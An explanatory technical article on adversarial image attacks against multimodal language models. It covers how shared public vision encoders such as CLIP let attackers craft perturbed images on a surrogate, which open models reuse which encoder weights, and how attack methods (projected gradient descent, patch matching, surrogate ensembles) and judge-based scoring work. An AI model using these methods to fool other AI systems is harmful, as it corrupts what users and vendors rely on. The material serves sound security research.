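# Attacking multimodal language models through the public image encoders they share

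## Public image encoders and the assistants built on them

A multimodal language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as many open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Most open multimodal models contain a separate network, the vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors for the language model to process. Developers often start from an encoder that another group has published rather than train one from scratch. A common choice has been CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

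Sharing public encoders weakens security. Someone who downloads a public encoder can search for small changes to a photograph that distort the encoder's output, then submit the changed photograph to any assistant that contains the same encoder. Images made this way have also fooled commercial assistants whose vendors do not name their encoders. Those assistants may contain the public encoder or a network trained further from it, or misleading images may tend to work on many networks, related or not. Both explanations can be true, and separating them starts with documenting which models share an encoder and how closely their versions match.

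### From image to answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described LLaVA, an open multimodal model with a simple design that many later systems share. The vision encoder *g* turns the image *X* into a grid of vectors, *Z* = *g*(*X*). A small trained module called the projector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA the projector is a single matrix *W*, so the converted vectors are *H* = *W* · *Z*. The language model takes *H* and the user's question and generates an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time.

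The language model receives an image only as vectors from the encoder. If the vectors for a photograph of a cat resemble those for a dog, the model can use only the wording of the question to correct the error.

The encoder is usually a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each patch, mixing in information from the others. In a name such as ViT-L/14, "L" is the size class (large) and "14" is the width of a patch in pixels. ViT-L/14 divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 by 16 patches and outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, one for each patch and one that summarizes the whole image.

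Projectors differ more than encoders do. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the single matrix with a two-layer network (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). BLIP-2 passes much less data to the language model, because a 188-million-parameter module called the Q-Former reduces the encoder's output to 32 vectors of 768 numbers each (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023, *BLIP-2*). OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction of a Google DeepMind system, inserts extra modules into the language model itself, at every layer, every second layer or every fourth, depending on the model version. These modules draw on the image vectors as the language model processes text (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023, *OpenFlamingo*).

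An attack on the encoder therefore has to meet two conditions, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) separate in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. The altered image must change the output of the encoder inside the assistant, and enough of that change must survive the projector and the language model to alter the text. They write this process as *y* = *L*(*M*(*f*(*I*)), *T*), where the image *I* passes through the encoder *f* and the projector *M*, and the language model *L* combines the result with the prompt *T* to produce the text *y*. An attacker who has the same encoder as the assistant can largely check the first condition on their own copy, but the second may still fail.

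The attacker also has to choose which of the encoder's outputs to disturb. Li and colleagues removed the encoder's last layer and passed on the vectors from the layer before it, because this worked slightly better. In LLaVA, too, the language model receives the grid of patch vectors, not the single summary vector that CLIP's training compares with captions. A change to an image can shift the summary vector much more than the patch vectors, so it may affect the assistant less than the encoder's usual score suggests.

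### What CLIP and SigLIP learn

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the web, using 500,000 search queries and taking at most 20,000 pairs per query to cover a wide range of subjects. They then trained an image encoder and a text encoder together from scratch. Each encoder produces an embedding, a vector (or set of vectors) that represents its input. Image and text embeddings lie in the same space, so a program can compare them directly.

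Training proceeds in batches. Given *N* images and their *N* captions, the program computes the similarity of every image to every caption and adjusts the weights so that the *N* true pairs score high and the *N*² − *N* false pairs score low. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion false pairings in each. For image *i*, with embedding **x**ᵢ and caption embedding **y**ᵢ, the loss is

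−log [ exp(*t* **x**ᵢ·**y**ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*t* **x**ᵢ·**y**ⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and *t* is a scale factor that the training also adjusts. A mirror-image term starts from each caption and compares it with all the images. The loss is small only when the true caption beats every other caption in the batch.

The resulting encoder gives a photograph of a dog an embedding close to that of the sentence "a photo of a dog", without needing a predefined list of categories. This makes it a good front end for a language model. It is also convenient for an attacker, who can describe any content in words, compute the description's embedding with the public text encoder, and use that embedding as the target for an image.

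Developers reuse public encoders in large part because training is expensive. The largest vision transformer in the CLIP series took 12 days to train on 256 V100 graphics processors. LLaVA-1.5, which starts from the finished encoder and a finished language model, took about 26 hours on eight A100s, a newer type. Li and colleagues give the expense of training everything together as a main reason for BLIP-2's design. The weights of its encoder and language model are frozen, or left unchanged, and only the module between them is trained.

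SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, learns by matching pictures to text, as OpenAI's CLIP does, but uses a different loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) treats every image–caption combination as a separate yes-or-no question. With *z* = 1 for a true pair and *z* = −1 for a false one, the loss for a combination is −log σ(*z*(*t* **x**·**y** + *b*)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *b* is an adjustable offset. Unlike in CLIP, the loss for one pair doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, which saves memory. SigLIP's training data also differs from CLIP's. It comes from WebLI, another large web collection.

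When a paper reports that an assistant is built on CLIP, it may mean OpenAI's weights or only the training method. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses "CLIP" for the general method, counts SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which follows an improved training recipe, among its variants, and gathers as many as 64 such encoders for its attacks. The name "SigLIP" also covers models trained differently, since some in the SigLIP paper started from random weights and others from an image network that was already public.

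### Adversarial images and access to the model

An adversarial image is an ordinary image changed so that a model responds wrongly while a person notices little or nothing. Researchers usually cap the change with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may move, expressed as a fraction of 255 brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues use a budget of 8/255, so a pixel value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Huang and colleagues allow 12/255. Each change is small, but the attacker can jointly adjust all 338,688 values in a 336-by-336-pixel colour image, guided by the encoder's gradients, which measure how its output responds to each value.

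An untargeted attack is meant to make a model give any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular one, such as describing a picture of a harbour as a bowl of fruit. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) stress that targeted attacks are harder to transfer between models, because the altered image has to convey the same false content to differently built systems.

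The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, whereas a black-box attacker has access to neither. A black-box attacker has two options. The first is to send the model many queries and learn from its replies, which costs money and may attract attention. The second is to make the image using a public stand-in, called the surrogate, and then submit it to the system under attack, called the victim model. If the image works on the victim model, it has transferred.

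The terms "white-box" and "black-box" fit poorly when a closed system may contain an open part. Suppose a company builds an assistant from a private language model and OpenAI's CLIP, and discloses neither. The attacker has no access to the system as a whole but already has the one component that processes the image. Huang and colleagues call an attack white-box if the victim's encoder is among the surrogates and black-box otherwise, so an attack on an encoder that differs from the surrogate by only a little extra training counts as black-box. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker in their setting knows nothing about the victim's encoder. Yet their default surrogate is CLIP ViT-L/14, and one of their victim models, OpenFlamingo, contains exactly those weights. The term "black-box" in a paper's abstract is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate and victim encoders were unrelated.

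### Degrees of relatedness

A finer scale is more useful. It describes the relation between two encoders, normally the surrogate and the one inside the victim model.

| Degree | What the two encoders share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Every weight, because the developer froze the encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 and the encoder inside OpenFlamingo |
| Descended weights | A starting point: one is the other after further training, perhaps at another resolution | CLIP ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels and its 336-pixel version |
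| Siblings | Developer, method and training data, but separate random starts | CLIP ViT-B/16 and CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Same method | Training on image–text pairs, with different data | CLIP and SigLIP |
| Unrelated | Only that both learned from photographs | CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions |

From here on, "encoder reuse" covers identical weights and weights descended from them. It excludes sibling encoders, which may well have learned similar things from the same 400 million pairs but did not get any weights from each other.

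The category of descended weights is wide. Radford and colleagues trained ViT-L/14 for 32 passes over the data and then for one more at 336 pixels, so the two versions should be very close. Other descendants have gone through several rounds of training with new objectives. Using a single label for both is a compromise, so when a study involves a distant descendant, it helps to check how far it is from the original.

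Distillation, in which developers train one network to reproduce another's outputs, also does not fit neatly on the scale, because it transfers behaviour without copying weights. An encoder can therefore start with the weights of one public model and learn much of what it computes from a second.

Systems that share an encoder's weights may still feed it different inputs. An attack image tuned at 224 pixels changes when a system resizes it, and some systems also cut it up. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how InternVL 2.5, a family of models from a project led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chooses a grid that fits the image's proportions, divides the image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and often adds a thumbnail of the whole. This process may shift and rescale a pattern tuned to one layout of patches.

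Attacks plausibly weaken from the top of the table to the bottom, but this needs to be tested experimentally. Zhang and colleagues have in effect set up such a test by using CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIP ViT-B/16, SigLIP and DINOv2 as alternative surrogates against the same LLaVA model.

### Which open models use which encoder

Gao and colleagues used a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 in all five OpenFlamingo models, which range from 3 to 9 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also used CLIP ViT-L/14 in the original LLaVA paper and kept it frozen through both stages of training. Anyone who downloads this encoder from OpenAI therefore has the exact image encoder weights used in both systems.

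Researchers often use LLaVA-1.5 as a victim model, but its encoder differs slightly from the 224-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14. Liu and colleagues switched to the 336-pixel version, the highest resolution available for CLIP, to give the language model finer detail. They don't list unfreezing the encoder among their changes, so LLaVA-1.5 holds the weights OpenAI published for the 336-pixel version. Zhang and colleagues attack a LLaVA-1.5 checkpoint and describe both its encoder and their surrogate as CLIP ViT-L/14. Their description doesn't give the surrogate's resolution. Unless it was also the 336-pixel version, the two encoders they treat as the same are different models, one closely derived from the other.

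Li and colleagues built some versions of BLIP-2 on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and others on the larger ViT-g/14 from EVA-CLIP, and they kept the encoder frozen in both cases. Zhang and colleagues identify the encoder of their BLIP-2 victim as EVA-CLIP. If an attacker has OpenAI's weights, a BLIP-2 victim's encoder may be identical to the attacker's or only trained by the same method. Readers can tell which only if the paper names the checkpoint.

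The InternVL family uses encoders called InternViT, which come in two sizes with different origins. The developers started the larger one, InternViT-6B, from random weights rather than CLIP's, as they state in *InternVL* (2023), and trained it with a CLIP-style contrastive loss. Later they attached it to a language model and continued training on next-token prediction. They also removed its last three layers, which had specialized in matching whole images to captions at the expense of local detail.

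Chen and colleagues initialized the small encoder, InternViT-300M, from the 336-pixel CLIP ViT-L wherever the two architectures allowed, to save compute on distillation. They then trained it to reproduce the outputs of InternViT-6B. *Mini-InternVL* (2024) reports the same starting weights and teacher. The encoder was next trained with a language model on next-token prediction, and a second round of this training on more varied data produced V2.5.

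The five InternVL3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters start from InternViT-300M V2.5, and the 38- and 78-billion-parameter models start from InternViT-6B V2.5 (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *InternVL3*, 2025). In the main training stage, the encoder, projector and language model are all trained together on about 200 billion tokens, three quarters of them from multimodal data.

Together, these documents change how at least one experiment should be read. Zhang and colleagues list InternViT among the encoders distinct from CLIP ViT-L/14 and present InternVL3 as a victim with a different architecture. But they test InternVL3-8B, whose encoder, InternViT-300M, descends through the 336-pixel CLIP from ViT-L/14, their default surrogate. This is encoder reuse by the definition above, although distillation, two rounds of next-token training and the joint training of InternVL3 separate the two encoders.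 Perhaps little of the original's weakness survives that much retraining, but a successful attack on InternVL3-8B is not clean evidence of transfer between unrelated encoders. The 38-billion-parameter model would have been a better test because its encoder shares no weights with CLIP.

The lineage of the image encoders in two other prominent 2025 releases is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL uses its own vision transformer and that Kimi-VL, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses one called MoonViT. Both encoders accept images at their native resolution. Zhang and colleagues list no starting weights for either, and their inventory calls for some caution. It describes InternViT as hierarchical, whereas Chen and colleagues describe the 6B model as a plain vision transformer with minor adjustments, and the checkpoint it lists for Qwen2.5-VL has the name of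 a text-only Qwen model. An encoder with a new name may still derive from an older one, as InternViT-300M shows, so both models are left unplaced in the table below.

| Model | Vision encoder | During multimodal training | Relation to CLIP ViT-L/14 (224 pixels) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, all five | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Frozen | Identical weights | Gao and colleagues |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Frozen | Identical weights | Liu and colleagues |
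| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Frozen, as in LLaVA | Descended, very close | Liu and colleagues |
| BLIP-2, ViT-L versions | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Frozen | Identical weights, last layer removed | Li and colleagues |
| BLIP-2, ViT-g versions | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | Frozen | Same method | Li and colleagues |
| InternVL 2.5, 1B to 8B | InternViT-300M | Trained further | Descended, distant | Chen and colleagues |
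| InternVL 2.5, 26B to 78B | InternViT-6B | Trained further | Same method at first, then next-token training | Chen and colleagues |
| InternVL3, 1B to 14B | InternViT-300M | Trained further | Descended, distant | Zhu and colleagues |
| InternVL3, 38B and 78B | InternViT-6B | Trained further | Same method at first, then next-token training | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Own vision transformer | Not stated | Unplaced | Zhang and colleagues |
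| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | Not stated | Unplaced | Zhang and colleagues |

### Are open models leaving frozen CLIP behind?

In these families, the 2023 entries all use a frozen encoder, usually OpenAI's. The later InternVL 2.5 and InternVL3 train the encoder along with the rest of the model, and Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL have encoders under their own names. Zhang and colleagues consider the old assumption that surrogate and victim contain the same or nearly the same encoder increasingly unrealistic.

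These few families are not a complete survey, though, and attack researchers picked several of the models because they were convenient to test. Jia and colleagues still described CLIP in 2026 as an encoder that many multimodal models use. LLaVA-1.5 remains a standard victim model in 2026 papers, three years after its release, so frozen CLIP may well be more common in published experiments than in the systems people now use.

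Developers who have moved away from *public weights* are harder to find. Zhu and colleagues say their method could train a multimodal model entirely from scratch, but they started from existing weights to reduce computing costs. For the smaller models, they used a descendant of CLIP. Other developers have the same incentive as long as good encoders are expensive to train and free to download.

Replacing CLIP also does not put the encoder out of an attacker's reach. Chen and colleagues trained InternViT-300M as part of a model, then extracted it and released it separately. Other developers can build on it as they did on CLIP, and attackers can use it as a surrogate. With open models, the attacker's difficulty is knowing or guessing which public encoder to download, not getting access to it.

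### What the commercial vendors disclose

Guesses about which image encoder a commercial assistant uses are hard to check. Zhu and colleagues, comparing InternVL3 with its rivals, list the weights and training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT as unavailable. Zhang and colleagues name an encoder for every open model they attack, but none for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jia and colleagues write that differences in architecture, encoder and training make the internal representations of closed systems, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, difficult to access or even approximate.

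Two of the three vendors have nonetheless published influential encoders. OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights, and Google's researchers released SigLIP. Either company could plausibly have reused its own encoder in a product, but the releases are at most circumstantial evidence of this. Neither release identifies the encoder inside a GPT or Gemini model, and a company able to train CLIP in 2021 could also have trained a successor and kept it private. Anthropic has no comparable public encoder in this record that Claude might use.

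If an image made on CLIP fools GPT-4o, that alone does not show how closely GPT-4o's encoder is related to CLIP. The two could have identical weights, unrelated training, or anything in between. With an open model whose encoder is documented, an experimenter can choose how closely the surrogate is related to the victim, vary that relation, and measure how much less effective the attack becomes.

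## How an adversarial image is made against an encoder and how its success is scored

In an encoder-level attack, the attacker keeps the weights of a public encoder fixed and uses gradients to adjust the pixels of one picture until the encoder's output changes in the desired way. The attack does not use the language model. Training also relies on gradients, but it adjusts the weights while the pictures stay fixed.

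Studies judge separately whether the finished image worked on a victim model, and they use different rules to do so, so two success rates of 60% can refer to very different attacks.

### Pushing an embedding away or pulling it towards a target

Write *f* for the surrogate encoder, *x* for the original image and *δ* for the change to its pixels. Attacks usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, cos(**a**, **b**) = **a**·**b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from where it started:

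maximize 1 − cos( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*x*) ), with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

A targeted attack pulls it towards the embedding of a chosen image *x*′, within the same limit:

minimize 1 − cos( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *f*(*x*′) )

The target can also be a sentence *s*. With CLIP's text encoder, *h*, the attacker maximizes cos( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *h*(*s*) ). An encoder trained without captions has no matching text encoder. *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses both text and image targets. It compares the embedding of the altered image with that of the target text. It also generates an image from the text with a text-to-image model and moves the altered image's embedding towards that of the generated image.

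Published attacks combine these forms. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, use a single loss to pull the image's embedding towards the target and push it away from the original. This loss has nearly the same form as CLIP's training loss, but with two candidates instead of a whole batch. Another variant, which Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline, is untargeted and moves the image's embedding away from that of its own caption.

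An attack's success can depend heavily on how it measures the distance between embeddings. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and scored the model's captions by their agreement with human-written ones. Captions for unaltered photographs scored 115.5. With a budget of 2/255, an attack on cosine similarity cut the score to 10.8, while one on ordinary (Euclidean) distance cut it only to 46.9. They attribute the difference to the Euclidean attack's ability to concentrate its changes in a few embedding dimensions to which the projector is not very sensitive.

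Most attacks compute each adversarial image from scratch. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a network that takes the embedding of any target image and outputs a pattern. Adding this pattern to an unrelated photograph should make the encoder produce the target's embedding. Training requires a lot of computation, but afterwards each new pattern takes only one pass through the network.

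### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to solve these problems is projected gradient descent, which changes the image in many small steps:

1. Start with *δ* at zero or at slight random noise.
2. Run *x* + *δ* through the encoder and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the encoder to find the gradient, which has one number per pixel value: how fast the loss would change if that value rose.
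4. Keep only the sign of each number and move every pixel value by the same small step, in the direction that helps.
5. Clip any change that exceeds ε, and any pixel that leaves the valid brightness range. This is the "projection".
6. Repeat from step 2.

A targeted attack with step size α and loss *L* applies the update *δ* ← clip( *δ* − α · sign(∇*L*), −ε, ε ). An untargeted attack adds the step instead of subtracting it.

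Using only the sign of the gradient suits the constraint because the budget limits each pixel separately. Changing a pixel that has a weak effect doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so every pixel can take a full step. The random start in step 1 is needed for an untargeted attack based only on the image's similarity to the original. Before any change, that similarity is exactly 1, the highest possible value, so the gradient is zero and the attack would never leave its starting point.

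### One step on a toy encoder

Suppose an image has three pixels and the encoder is a matrix that turns them into two numbers:

*f*(*x*) = ( *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ )

Pixels with brightness levels (10, 4, 3) have the embedding (6, 10). The attacker wants (12, 2), which is 10 units away. We use the squared distance as the loss to keep the arithmetic short, so the loss is now 100.

The current embedding minus the target is (−6, 8). Pixel 1 affects only the first output, with weight 1, so its gradient is 2 × (−6) = −12. Pixel 2 affects both outputs, with weights −1 and 1, so its gradient is 2 × (6 + 8) = 28. Pixel 3 affects only the second output, with weight 2, so its gradient is 2 × 16 = 32. The attack moves each pixel against the sign of its gradient, so with a step of one brightness level the pixels become (11, 3, 2).

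The new embedding is (8, 7), and the distance to the target falls from 10 to about 6.4. Another step gives the pixels (12, 2, 1), the embedding (10, 4) and a distance of 2.8. A third step would reduce the distance to 1, but if the budget is two levels, clipping cancels that step and the attack stops at 2.8.

Random changes of the same size increase the squared distance on average. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by one level, the average rises from 100 to 107. The attack works because its changes to the pixels all move the encoder's output in the same direction, and a real image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values to change. Unlike the toy encoder, a real one is nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the image does and the attacker has to take many short steps.

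Running an attack for more steps does not always raise its success on a model the attacker has never seen. As Jia and colleagues lengthened their attack, average success on six commercial models rose to a peak and then fell by one to three points. They used 100 image pairs per model, so the drop may be noise, but the extra steps had clearly stopped helping.

### Matching patches as well as the whole

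The toy attack is tailored to one matrix, so the same pixel changes could move a different encoder's output somewhere else. Attackers therefore add refinements meant to keep the image from depending on the details of one surrogate.

One refinement is to disturb the patch vectors, which LLaVA's language model receives, and not just the global vector that summarizes the image. Mei and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with a budget of 2/255. Attacking the global vector alone cut the caption score from 115.5 to 43.6, attacking both kinds of vector cut it to 22.0, and attacking the patch vectors alone cut it to 10.8. Their surrogate was the same type of encoder as the victim's, so the result mainly concerns how damage reaches the language model and bears only indirectly on transfer. It should still hold for any victim that uses patch vectors.

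Mei and colleagues also give two bounds. If an attack changes the patch vectors by Δ and the projector is a single matrix *W*, the language model's input changes by at least σ·Δ, where σ is the smallest factor by which *W* stretches any direction. So a linear projector with σ above zero can't erase the attack. They also estimate that an attack on the global vector disturbs the patches by at most about 3/√*n* as much as it disturbs the global vector, where *n* is the number of patches. For 256 patches, that is roughly a fifth. The first bound doesn't strictly cover LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has two layers, and a changed input need not change the answer.

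Zhang and colleagues describe VT-Attack as an untargeted method that simultaneously disturbs the individual patch vectors, the relations between them and the overall meaning of the image. An encoder that resists one kind of disturbance may still be vulnerable to another.

For a targeted attack, patches raise a difficulty that the global vector avoids. The bowl in the target image may sit where the harbour image has sky, so it makes little sense to match patches by position. Feature optimal alignment, an attack that Jia and colleagues introduced and later extended, first groups each image's patch vectors into a small number of clusters. It then pairs the clusters by optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one set of weights onto another. The loss is

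*L* = Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ (1 − cos( **u**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ ))

where **u**ᵢ and **v**ⱼ are cluster centres in the altered and target images, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight moved from one to the other.

Suppose each side has two clusters. Moving the first cluster to the other side's first or second cluster has a cost of 0.2 or 0.9, and moving the second has a cost of 0.8 or 0.3. Pairing first with first and second with second gives an average cost of (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. Matching every cluster on one side with every cluster on the other raises the average to 0.55 and pulls each cluster towards content it doesn't resemble.

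The extended version also lets a cluster with no good partner send less than its full weight, because a forced match would probably exploit some quirk of the surrogate. When Jia and colleagues removed patch matching, average success on the six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 69.2%. It was 81.2% when they kept matching but forced every cluster to find a partner. They also prove that a step guided by optimal transport beats one guided by uniform matching if the victim's gradients favour the correct pairs. The proof does not show that any commercial model meets this condition.

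### Crops, several surrogates and captioned regions

A pattern tuned to one fixed view of an image can fail when the victim model resizes or tiles its input. M-Attack, as Wang and colleagues summarize it, takes random crops of the altered image, resizes them and aligns their features with the target's. Patterns that help in only one position cancel out over many crops, leaving those that suggest the target in every crop, so each part of the image has to carry some of the false content.

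Jia and colleagues compute each step of the attack from several copies of the image, some darker, some brighter and all slightly tinted, and average the gradients. Without these copies, the success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5%, the largest drop from removing any one component.

Using several surrogates applies the same averaging to encoders. The attacker adds up their losses, sometimes with weights, and follows the combined gradient. In the toy example, the first encoder's gradient was (−12, 28, 32). If a second encoder's gradient is (20, 24, 10), the sum is (8, 52, 42). The two gradients have the same sign on pixels 2 and 3, so the sum keeps it. On pixel 1 their signs differ, and the sum takes the second encoder's sign because its value is larger in magnitude. The combined gradient mostly reflects what the surrogates have in common, which an unseen encoder may also share.

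Zhang and colleagues report that such generic measures raised their attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 16.6% of images, with one surrogate, to 80.0%, with three CLIP encoders and random transformations of the input.

However, large ensembles make a success harder to interpret, because the more encoders an attacker includes, the more likely it is that one of them is closely related to the victim's. Li and colleagues combine CLIP, DINOv2 and the encoder of InternVL3-1B, and one of their victims is InternVL3-8B, whose encoder started from the same public weights as the 1B model's. They also found that leaving out CLIP hurt the attack more than leaving out either of the others. This could mean that CLIP has learned something general about images or that many victims use encoders derived from it.

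The grounding-driven attack of Zhang and colleagues concerns where in the picture to make the changes. They first compared which patches matter most to different models. The fifth of patches with the most weight in CLIP's attention overlapped with the top fifth in LLaVA's by about 20%, which is what chance would produce. When they instead chose the patches that best supported a caption of the image, the overlap with LLaVA's rose to about 36%. That is still modest, but it suggests that caption support is a better guide than the encoder's own attention to which patches an unseen model will use.

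Their attack obtains a short caption, maps how strongly each region supports it and gives those regions more of the budget. The limit for pixel *i* is

εᵢ = *r*ε + (1 − *r*)ε · *m*ᵢ / *m̄*

where *m*ᵢ is the pixel's relevance to the caption, *m̄* is the average relevance and *r* is the share of the budget that every pixel gets regardless. The loss then pushes the image away from its caption and its original embedding, and pushes the patches for each noun phrase away from what they originally encoded. A caption of a dog on grass would direct most of the change to the dog. Changes to the grass might shift the surrogate's embedding just as far, but the victim's answer depends less on them.

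### Attacking the whole model

An end-to-end attack replaces the embedding in the objective with the victim's text. If *y* is the correct answer, *T* the prompt and *p* the probability that the complete model gives each token, the untargeted form is

maximize −Σₖ log *p*( *y*ₖ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁, *x* + *δ*, *T* )

In an untargeted attack, the attacker makes the correct words as unlikely as possible. A targeted attack instead makes a particular string of words likely. An encoder-level attack, by contrast, can only change what the image appears to show.

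An end-to-end attack requires gradients through the encoder, the projector and the language model, and so the weights of all three. Without the victim's weights, an attacker has to use another complete model as the surrogate and hope that the result transfers. An end-to-end attack also usually takes longer. Zhang and colleagues measured 28.4 seconds per image for an end-to-end attack and between 5.6 and 10.3 seconds for the encoder-level attacks. In a test on COCO captions, Mei and colleagues reported 41.9 hours for an end-to-end attack and 8.5 hours for their own. Encoder-level attacks are not always faster, though. VT-Attack took 65.0 hours in the same comparison because it ran for ten times as many steps.

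An end-to-end attack, which targets the whole model, is more precise than an attack on the encoder alone. On LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the caption score to 3.1, close to the 7.1 that Mei and colleagues reached through the encoder. On questions about text in images, end-to-end images cut the model's score from 37.1 to 0.0, while encoder-level images cut it to 10.1. But the end-to-end attack needs a new image for each task. When Mei and colleagues took end-to-end images made to spoil captions and used them on questions, or the reverse, much of the effect disappeared.

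Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's encoder but not its language model or prompt. They cite FireLLaVA, a commercial model openly built on CLIP, as a realistic case. Their surrogate combines the encoder with a public projector that adapts image features to an instruction. They use a language model to generate an instruction that might have produced the target answer and to rephrase it several ways. The attack uses all the versions so that the image doesn't depend on one wording.

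### What counts as a success

When a question has a known answer, the simplest rule is to count the attack as successful if the model answers wrongly. Classification and short factual questions can be scored this way without a judge.

Captions have no single right answer, so most studies use another model to judge them. Zhang and colleagues show the judge the original image and the victim's caption for the altered one, and ask whether the caption could reasonably describe the original. The attack counts as a success if the judge answers no. They don't show the judge the altered image, which is a sensible precaution because the judge is also a multimodal model and the image might fool it too.

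For targeted attacks, Jia and colleagues have the victim model describe both the altered image and the target image, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a success. They instruct GPT-4o to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or lack details, and not to penalize small differences. An attack can therefore succeed if the victim names roughly the right subject, even if it doesn't produce the attacker's sentence. Li and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful when similarity to the target is above 0.5, and an untargeted attack when similarity to the original is below 0.5.

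Under a looser rule, the evaluator shows the victim model the altered image, asks whether the target description fits it, and counts "partially relevant" as a success. Because the question names the target, a model that tends to agree may give this answer for almost any image and description. The success rate means little unless the evaluator also asks the same question about the unaltered image.

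Mei and colleagues report how far the average score falls, for example by 94.5% on COCO captions at 4/255, instead of counting successes. This figure is not a success rate, because we can't tell from an average how many images failed.

### Budget, prompt and judge

Even under the same scoring rule, success rates depend on the attack's set-up. Perturbation budgets in these studies range from 2/255 (Mei and colleagues) to 16/255 (Jia and colleagues; Li and colleagues). On LLaVA, raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the success rate of the grounding-driven attack from about 55% to 66%.

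Attacks can also define the budget differently. In the grounding-driven attack, ε is the average limit over all pixels, not the maximum. By default, every pixel gets a fifth of the budget and the rest goes to the regions relevant to the caption. If the relevant objects fill a quarter of the picture, with equal relevance throughout and none elsewhere, the formula lets pixels there change by about 27 levels at a nominal budget of 8. Rival attacks limit every pixel to 8, which affects the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues spread the budget evenly, their attack scored 48.8% on LLaVA against VT-Attack's 46.0%, and 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL against 31.4%. Most of its lead on LLaVA, and all of it on Qwen2.5-VL, therefore comes from letting some pixels change more. However, its pictures are about as close to the originals as those of its rivals by standard measures of image similarity.

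The prompt affects how much the answer depends on the picture. At 2/255, the images made by Mei and colleagues reduced three models' caption scores by 90.6% on average, but reduced their accuracy on a general question-answering test by only 40.3%. The models attended more to the words of the prompt when answering questions than when writing captions, and a question often reveals part of its answer. The length of the response may matter too. Jia and colleagues ask for at most 25 words and Li and colleagues for at most 20, which pushes the model to name one main subject. A longer description might mention both the false content and the true.

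Judges also disagree with one another. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 100 examples to four judge models and compared their yes-or-no decisions. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 84% to 98%, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o closest and two Gemini models furthest apart. All four agreed on 82 examples. The judges are reasonably consistent, but two that differ on 16 of 100 images could produce success rates up to 16 points apart, which is more than the gap between many competing attacks. The check also compares the models only with each other, so it could miss a bias that all four share but a person would notice.

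The reference text a judge compares against may matter even more. Li and colleagues' attack scored 78.4% on GPT-4o when the reference was the victim's own description of the target, but 23.2% on another dataset with human-written captions as references. The pictures also differed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Success rates measured on small samples are noisy. Jia and colleagues report 85.5% average success on 100 image pairs per model and 75.0% for the same attack on 1,000. For a single model, a rate near 75% measured on 100 images is uncertain by about 8 points either way, which could account for much of the gap. They also chose their settings on samples of 100, which tends to inflate the success rate on such samples.

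### The missing floor

Models also make mistakes on ordinary images. The floor rate is the success rate that unaltered or randomly altered images would score under the same rule as the attack. Many studies don't report it, but Zhang and colleagues do for questions about text in images. They define success as turning a right answer into a wrong one, so unaltered images should score zero, but they list 51.2% for LLaVA. Their figures for this task therefore look like plain error rates.

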